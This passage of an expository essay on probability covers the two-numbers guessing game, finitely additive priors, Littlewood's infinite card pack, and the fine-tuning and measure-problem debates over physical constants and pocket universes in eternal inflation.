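Gnedin shows that the opponent has to do more than write numbers that are close together. If the opponent always writes a multiple of 3 and the next whole number, a player who notices the pattern wins every time. When she sees 3,000,000, for example, she knows that the other number is larger. The numbers don't have to be close, either, since an opponent who writes k million and (k + 1) million does just as well as one who writes k and k + 1.

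The opponent can even keep the player's long-run share of wins at one half. In Gnedin's repeated version, the opponent draws k from 1 to m in round m, so the player's advantage in that round is at most 1/(2m). Over the first million rounds, these advantages add up to at most about seven extra wins. The opponent uses a different proper distribution in each round and never needs a uniform distribution over all the integers.

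### Holding the player to exactly one half

An opponent who writes neighbouring integers can keep the player's chance of winning a single game at exactly 1/2 only by making every pair equally likely. Otherwise some number would be more likely to be the larger of its pair than the smaller, or the reverse, and the player could use that to win more than half the time. But this would require a fair lottery over the integers.

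Allowing other pairs of numbers doesn't help the opponent. The threshold rule wins with probability above 1/2 against every pair, so its average probability of winning is also above 1/2, whatever probability measure the opponent uses to choose the pair. We can group the pairs by whether the player's advantage is at least 1/10, between 1/100 and 1/10, between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and so on. By countable additivity, at least one of these groups has positive probability, so the average advantage is positive.

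So no probability measure can make every number equally likely to be the larger or the smaller, because then no rule could beat 1/2, and the threshold rule does. For the same reason, the odds in the envelope puzzle can't be even at every y under a proper prior. *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles* (Samet, Samet and Schmeidler, 2003) traces both puzzles to a more general result about ranking any number of random quantities.

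An infinite total weight can make the odds look even stranger. Nalebuff describes a puzzle by the mathematician J. E. Littlewood about an infinite pack of cards, which Littlewood called a "monstrous hypothesis". One card has 0 on one side and 1 on the other, ten have 1 and 2, a hundred have 2 and 3, and so on. Two players look at opposite sides of a card, and the higher number wins. A player who sees 5 knows that ten times as many cards have 5 and 6 as have 4 and 5, so she gives herself a 1/11 chance of winning. Her opponent also gives himself a chance of at most 1/11, although one of them must win.

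If we stop the pack at some large number, about nine-tenths of the cards are of the last kind. Each player then sees the highest number about 45 percent of the time and always wins in that case. The other 55 percent of the time, they win with probability about 1/11, so their overall chance of winning is one half.

A probability that is only finitely additive would let the opponent hold the player's chance of guessing correctly to exactly 1/2. *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference* (Lane and Sudderth, 1978) proves that such probabilities can make the next number in a sequence equally likely to fall in any of the gaps left by the earlier ones. With one earlier number, the next is equally likely to be larger or smaller.

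Suppose the opponent chooses k by a fair lottery over the integers and writes k and k + 1, while the player uses a standard normal threshold. The probabilities that the threshold falls between k and k + 1 add up to 1 over all k, so fewer than a thousand of them can exceed 1/1,000. The lottery gives those values of k a total probability of zero, so the player's advantage is at most 1/2,000 with probability 1. The same argument works with any smaller positive number in place of 1/1,000, so her overall probability of winning is exactly 1/2, even though it is above 1/2 for every pair the opponent could write.

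Heath and Sudderth (1976) show more generally, in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, that when losses are bounded, a decision rule is optimal under some finitely additive prior if and only if no other rule beats it by at least some fixed positive margin in every case. Blind guessing meets this condition because any threshold rule's advantage is arbitrarily small for some pairs of numbers. So someone who believes the opponent is using the fair lottery can consistently think that a coin toss is as good as a threshold, even though she knows that, whatever the two numbers are, the threshold gives her a better chance of winning.

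## Constants of nature and infinitely many universes

The laws of physics contain constants, such as the strength of gravity and the mass of the electron, that physicists have to measure because no known theory predicts them. Life seems to be possible only if some of these constants lie in narrow ranges, which physicists call fine-tuning. Some physicists and philosophers argue that constants in these ranges are too improbable to be a coincidence, and explain them by a designer or by a vast number of universes with different constants. But if a constant could have had any positive value, calculating the probability that it lies in a narrow range requires a probability distribution over an infinite range.

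### The normalisability objection

In *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pruss (2003) imagines a constant K that equals 12.4, where life is possible only if K is between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could be any positive number below a million, a uniform distribution would give the life-permitting range a probability of 12.2/1,000,000, or about 1 in 82,000. If K has no upper limit, no probability measure gives equal probabilities to intervals of equal length. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup raised this objection in 2001.

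We could instead draw K uniformly between 0 and L and let L grow. The probability of the life-permitting range is then 12.2/L, which tends to zero. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup object that the same reasoning applies to any finite range, however wide. If life were possible for every K between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000, nobody would be impressed that K permits life, but the limiting probability of that range is also zero, so the argument from fine-tuning is no better than an argument from coarse tuning.

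An improper prior doesn't help either. It gives the wide range about 820 million times the weight of the narrow one, but the argument depends on the probability of a single range, and these weights can't be converted into probabilities because their total is infinite.

### Pruss's defence of coarse tuning

Pruss accepts the coarse-tuning argument. If we knew that K was below 10¹⁰⁰, a uniform distribution would give the wide range a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Removing the upper limit only adds possible values outside the range, so it shouldn't make K more likely to fall inside it.

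Pruss supports this with the example of a bomb that will explode at an unknown place in an infinite universe. Suppose a bet costs you $100 if the bomb explodes within a thousand miles of Earth and wins you $1 otherwise. Before you decide, someone will tell you whether it will explode within 10¹⁰⁰ miles. If it will, an ordinary calculation shows that the bet is worth taking, and if it won't, you can't lose. You should therefore accept the bet whatever you hear, so Pruss concludes that you should also accept it without being told. Similar reasoning failed in Dubins's example, where there were infinitely many possible announcements, but here there are only two, so finite additivity is enough to justify it.

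Pruss therefore gives K a probability that is shift-invariant but only finitely additive. One objection is that statisticians would lose theorems that depend on countable additivity, such as the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, suitably scaled sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve. Pruss replies that in practice we need to know how close a finite sum is to the bell curve, and he sketches a proof that a standard bound on this error requires only finite additivity.

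But finite additivity brings back Dubins's problem. Any measurement places K in a bounded interval, so it counts decisively against the unbiased draw and in favor of any rival hypothesis that gives every interval a positive probability. Since every possible result would have refuted the unbiased draw, it is hard to see why the actual result should persuade us to reject it.

Pruss admits that few people would risk $10,000 to win $1 on a bet that they lose only if K is below 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He thinks risk aversion may explain this. He points out that if people instead have a good reason to give that range a positive probability, the normalisability objection fails too, because K no longer needs a uniform distribution.

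He also leaves unsolved the problem of which constant to treat as uniform. Physicists could rewrite the law using C = e^(−K), which lies between 0 and 1. If C is uniform, the narrow range has a probability of about 0.0003 and the wide one about 0.9999999999. Coarse tuning would therefore be astonishing if we used K but almost inevitable if we used C. As with Bertrand's number and its square, the problem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

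### Barnes's limits from physical theory

In *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, Barnes (2017) replies that the objection applies to every theory with free parameters. Suppose one theory allows a parameter to have any value between 0 and 1, while a rival requires it to be exactly 0.5. An experiment then places it within 0.00005 of 0.50002. This result has a probability of 0.0001 under the first theory with a uniform prior, and 1 under the rival, so it strongly supports the rival. If the first theory instead gave equal weight to every positive value, we couldn't calculate the probability of this result or any other. Barnes concludes that a theory whose parameters have no proper (normalisable) prior isn't testable.

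This conclusion is too strong. Even a flat prior often gives a proper posterior after one measurement, and physicists can use that posterior to test the theory's predictions for the next measurement. But this doesn't solve the problem for the fine-tuning argument, which needs a probability for the life-permitting range before any measurement.

Barnes also argues that current theories supply their own limits. We can give Newton's gravitational constant any value by changing units, so he chooses units in which it, the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant all equal 1. Masses then become multiples of the Planck mass, about 0.02 milligrams. By a rough calculation, a single particle heavier than this would be its own black hole, so physicists can't trust current theories above that mass. Barnes takes the Planck mass as the upper limit for masses, with a corresponding limit for energy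 densities. With uniform priors up to these limits, the probability of a life-permitting value is about 10⁻³³ for the Higgs field's value in empty space, which helps set the masses of particles, and about 10⁻⁹⁰ for the energy density of empty space.

Barnes notes that physicists usually expect parameters without units to have values near 1. A prior can therefore favour such values and still cover an infinite range.

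The first step assumes that a constant couldn't have had a value at which our theories break down. Barnes defends this by saying that a constant exists only within its theory, but a better theory might allow a different range. *Screams for Explanation* (2018) argues that the second step is circular. Numbers near 1 are typical only if we assume a distribution with a width of about 1, and a width of 10⁻¹⁴ would make much smaller numbers typical. Barnes can answer that testing a theory requires some prior, but that doesn't show which prior is right.

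### Maximum-entropy priors

In *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021) replace the uniform prior with a maximum-entropy prior. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, so this prior is the most uncertain distribution that fits what we know. On a bounded interval, that is the uniform distribution. On the positive half-line, no distribution has maximum entropy without a further condition, because the entropy of a uniform distribution between 0 and L increases with L. They therefore assume that the constant has a finite mean μ, which gives the density e^(−x/μ)/μ.

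We can't estimate μ from the measured value, because we could only have measured one that permits life. We therefore choose the μ that makes the life-permitting range most probable, which gives an upper bound on that probability. Suppose the range runs from x(1 − ε) to x(1 + ε) for small ε. The best μ is then close to x, so the density at x is about 1/(ex). Multiplying this by the range's width, 2εx, gives a bound of 2ε/e, or about 0.74ε.

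They use an estimate of ε = 10⁻⁶⁰ for the ratio of the gravitational constant to the square of the Hubble constant, which measures the expansion rate of the universe, so the tuning is extremely fine. They use a life-permitting range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for the size of the density ripples in the early universe. This gives a bound of about 0.70, so they call the tuning coarse.

The same method gives sensible results for Pruss's imaginary constant:

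| Assumption about K | Probability of 8.0 to 20.2 | Probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and a million | 0.000012 | almost 1 |
| Limit of uniform draws from 0 to L | 0 | 0 |
| e^(−K) uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.0003 | almost 1 |
| Maximum entropy with the best μ | 0.33 | almost 1 |

The maximum-entropy bound avoids the coarse-tuning objection because it depends on the ratio of the range's endpoints, not the distance between them. It also handles some changes of scale well. Replacing a constant with its square roughly doubles the bound for a narrow range, which hardly matters when ε is 10⁻⁶⁰. For the density ripples, squaring raises the bound from 0.70 to about 0.945.

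The result still depends on which distributions we allow. If a constant can be negative as well as positive, the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and variance is a bell curve. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues get a bound of 0.48ε if they fix the mean at 0, but a bound of 1 if they leave it free, because a very narrow curve can then fit inside the life-permitting range. Even with the mean fixed at 0, the bound is 1 if the range contains 0. Barnes's range for the energy density of empty space does contain 0, so we would find no fine-tuning with this method where he calculates a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰.

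### Counting pocket universes

Many cosmologists think the early universe went through a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, called inflation. Norton (2018), in *Eternal Inflation*, explains why inflation may never stop everywhere. Quantum fluctuations keep some regions inflating, and these grow so fast that they fill most of space. Where inflation stops, it leaves a "pocket universe", and ours would be one of infinitely many.

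In some theories, each pocket universe gets its own randomly generated constants, which could explain fine-tuning. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) compares this to dealing poker hands everywhere, all the time, until someone gets a royal flush. We can calculate the odds of a royal flush, but not the odds of getting a pocket like ours. If infinitely many pockets permit life and infinitely many don't, the life-permitting share is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

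Cosmologists usually try to define probabilities across infinitely many universes by counting up to some cutoff, then letting the cutoff grow. The physicist Alan Guth, who proposed inflation, used the integers to show that the answer depends on the order of counting, as in the relabelled lottery. Pocket universes don't have a usual order like the integers do. No pocket forms in the future of another, so according to relativity, observers can disagree about which formed first.

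The relative frequency of two kinds of pocket can depend on the cutoff. Suppose the two kinds form in equal numbers, and the number of new pockets doubles at every step. Observers appear one step after a pocket of the first kind forms, and two steps after one of the second kind does. If we count only the pockets that have observers by a certain time, the first kind outnumbers the second by about 2 to 1, however late that time is. If we instead count all the pockets that have formed by then, including those where observers appear later, the two kinds are equally common.

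In the models Norton describes, the volume of inflating space grows about 20-fold in each very short unit of time. If we count only the universes that form before a cutoff time, most of them form shortly before it, just as most cases in Flatland are near the edge, so a later cutoff doesn't help. Counting this way makes a universe as old as ours extremely rare compared with slightly younger ones, which Guth calls the youngness problem.

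Cutoffs have also produced opposite answers about how likely inflation was. Wenmackers describes a standard measure on simple model universes. The measure's total is infinite because of universes with almost no spatial curvature. Gary Gibbons and Neil Turok treated universes as the same if no observation could distinguish them from a perfectly flat one, and found that inflation was exponentially unlikely. Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam kept these universes separate and concluded that almost all universes are nearly flat, which would remove one of the original reasons for proposing inflation.

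The measure problem remains unsolved (Janssen, *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, 2026), and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) counts the resulting loss of predictive power as a weakness of inflation. According to *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), most approaches to the problem nevertheless lead to similar conclusions. In its models, a finite patch of one kind of universe contains infinitely many patches of two other kinds, so the first kind seems improbable. But if there are infinitely many patches of the first kind too, comparing the totals still requires a cutoff.

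### Guth, Norton and Wenmackers on the lottery

Guth keeps the standard axioms of probability, so he rejects a uniform lottery over the pockets. He and many other cosmologists expect further work to identify the right cutoff. Their critics Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argue that if everything possible happens infinitely often and no cutoff is better than another, the theory predicts nothing.

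Norton thinks both sides wrongly assume that predictions need probabilities. In his view, we can use probabilities only where physical facts support them. Here, he argues, the facts give us no reason to favour any pocket, or any way of numbering them, so the chance of a set of pockets must stay the same under every renumbering. That leaves three main cases:

- A finite set is "unlikely", and more so the fewer pockets it has.
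- An infinite set that leaves out infinitely many pockets is "as likely as not".
- An infinite set that leaves out only finitely many is "likely".

This logic makes very weak predictions. Suppose infinitely many pockets have a density within 10 percent of some value, infinitely many more are within 20 percent, and infinitely many are outside both ranges. A pocket then has the same chance of being within 10 percent as of being within 20 percent. Sampling doesn't help. If we draw 1,000 numbers from separate infinite lotteries, Norton gives the same chance to getting 0, 500 or 1,000 even numbers.

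That last result depends on letting him rearrange whole lists of a thousand draws however he likes. If we instead assume that the draws are independent and that each is even with probability 1/2, which finite additivity allows, the share of even numbers will probably be close to a half, as with coin tosses.

Wenmackers objects that many of the renumberings involve "peeking". To list two odd numbers for every even one, or ten quarters for every penny from an infinite sack, we have to look at each item before deciding where to put it. She argues that an item's type shouldn't affect its place in the order. This is a good reason to reject such lists, but it doesn't determine which cutoff to use for the pockets. Neither method in the doubling example uses a pocket's kind, yet one gives a ratio of 2 to 1 and the other gives 1 to 1.

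She recommends using several formalisms, since each preserves different distinctions. Finitely additive probabilities can distinguish the set of even-numbered tickets from the set of multiples of 7, but not a single ticket from a set of a million. Norton's logic and an infinite measure that counts tickets can distinguish the two finite sets but not the two infinite ones. Infinitesimal probabilities can distinguish both pairs.

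Comparing these results can show whether a difficulty comes from the formalism or from the universe it describes. For the pockets, Wenmackers concludes that the main difficulty is the lack of a natural order, which no formalism can supply. She also questions whether the pockets are countable. In one model, inflating space branches like a binary tree, and the endless paths through it correspond to the numbers between 0 and 1. Lebesgue measure gives these paths a uniform distribution, as it does for endless coin flips, although the branching points are still countable.

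### Not knowing a value and drawing one

As with Bartha's two biased coins, a probability can describe our ignorance instead of a physical process. Barnes uses an urn that holds one yellow ball and 99 purple ones. Suppose we think that whoever picks a ball is equally likely to ignore colour or to have a favourite, and that either colour is equally likely to be the favourite. If the urn is transparent, someone with a favourite colour will get it, so our probability of yellow should be

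1/2 × 1/100 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.255.

The actual chance is 1/100, 1 or 0, depending on who is picking. Our figure of 0.255 reflects our uncertainty about who that is.

The same is true of the prior for K if there is only one universe, because nobody knows of a process that selected its constants. The physicists Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald criticise a similar assumption about the universe's initial state, which they compare to "a blindfolded Creator throwing a dart". Without a random draw, no physical chance could show whether to treat K or e^(−K) as uniform. Someone can still choose a prior to express ignorance, but any small probability they calculate then depends partly on that choice.

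Eternal inflation could provide an actual random draw of the constants if quantum processes set them in each pocket universe. That draw need not be uniform over an infinite range, so it could follow an ordinary probability measure. Norton compares the situation to an infinite collection of fair coins, one of which is ours. The physics of tossing gives our coin a 1/2 chance of heads, even though the share of heads among all the coins depends on how we count them. Following the history of a single region of space also avoids counting pockets, but the resulting probabilities depend on the region's initial state. The problem of a fair lottery arises again when we ask which of the infinitely many pockets is ours, and no known physical process makes that selection.
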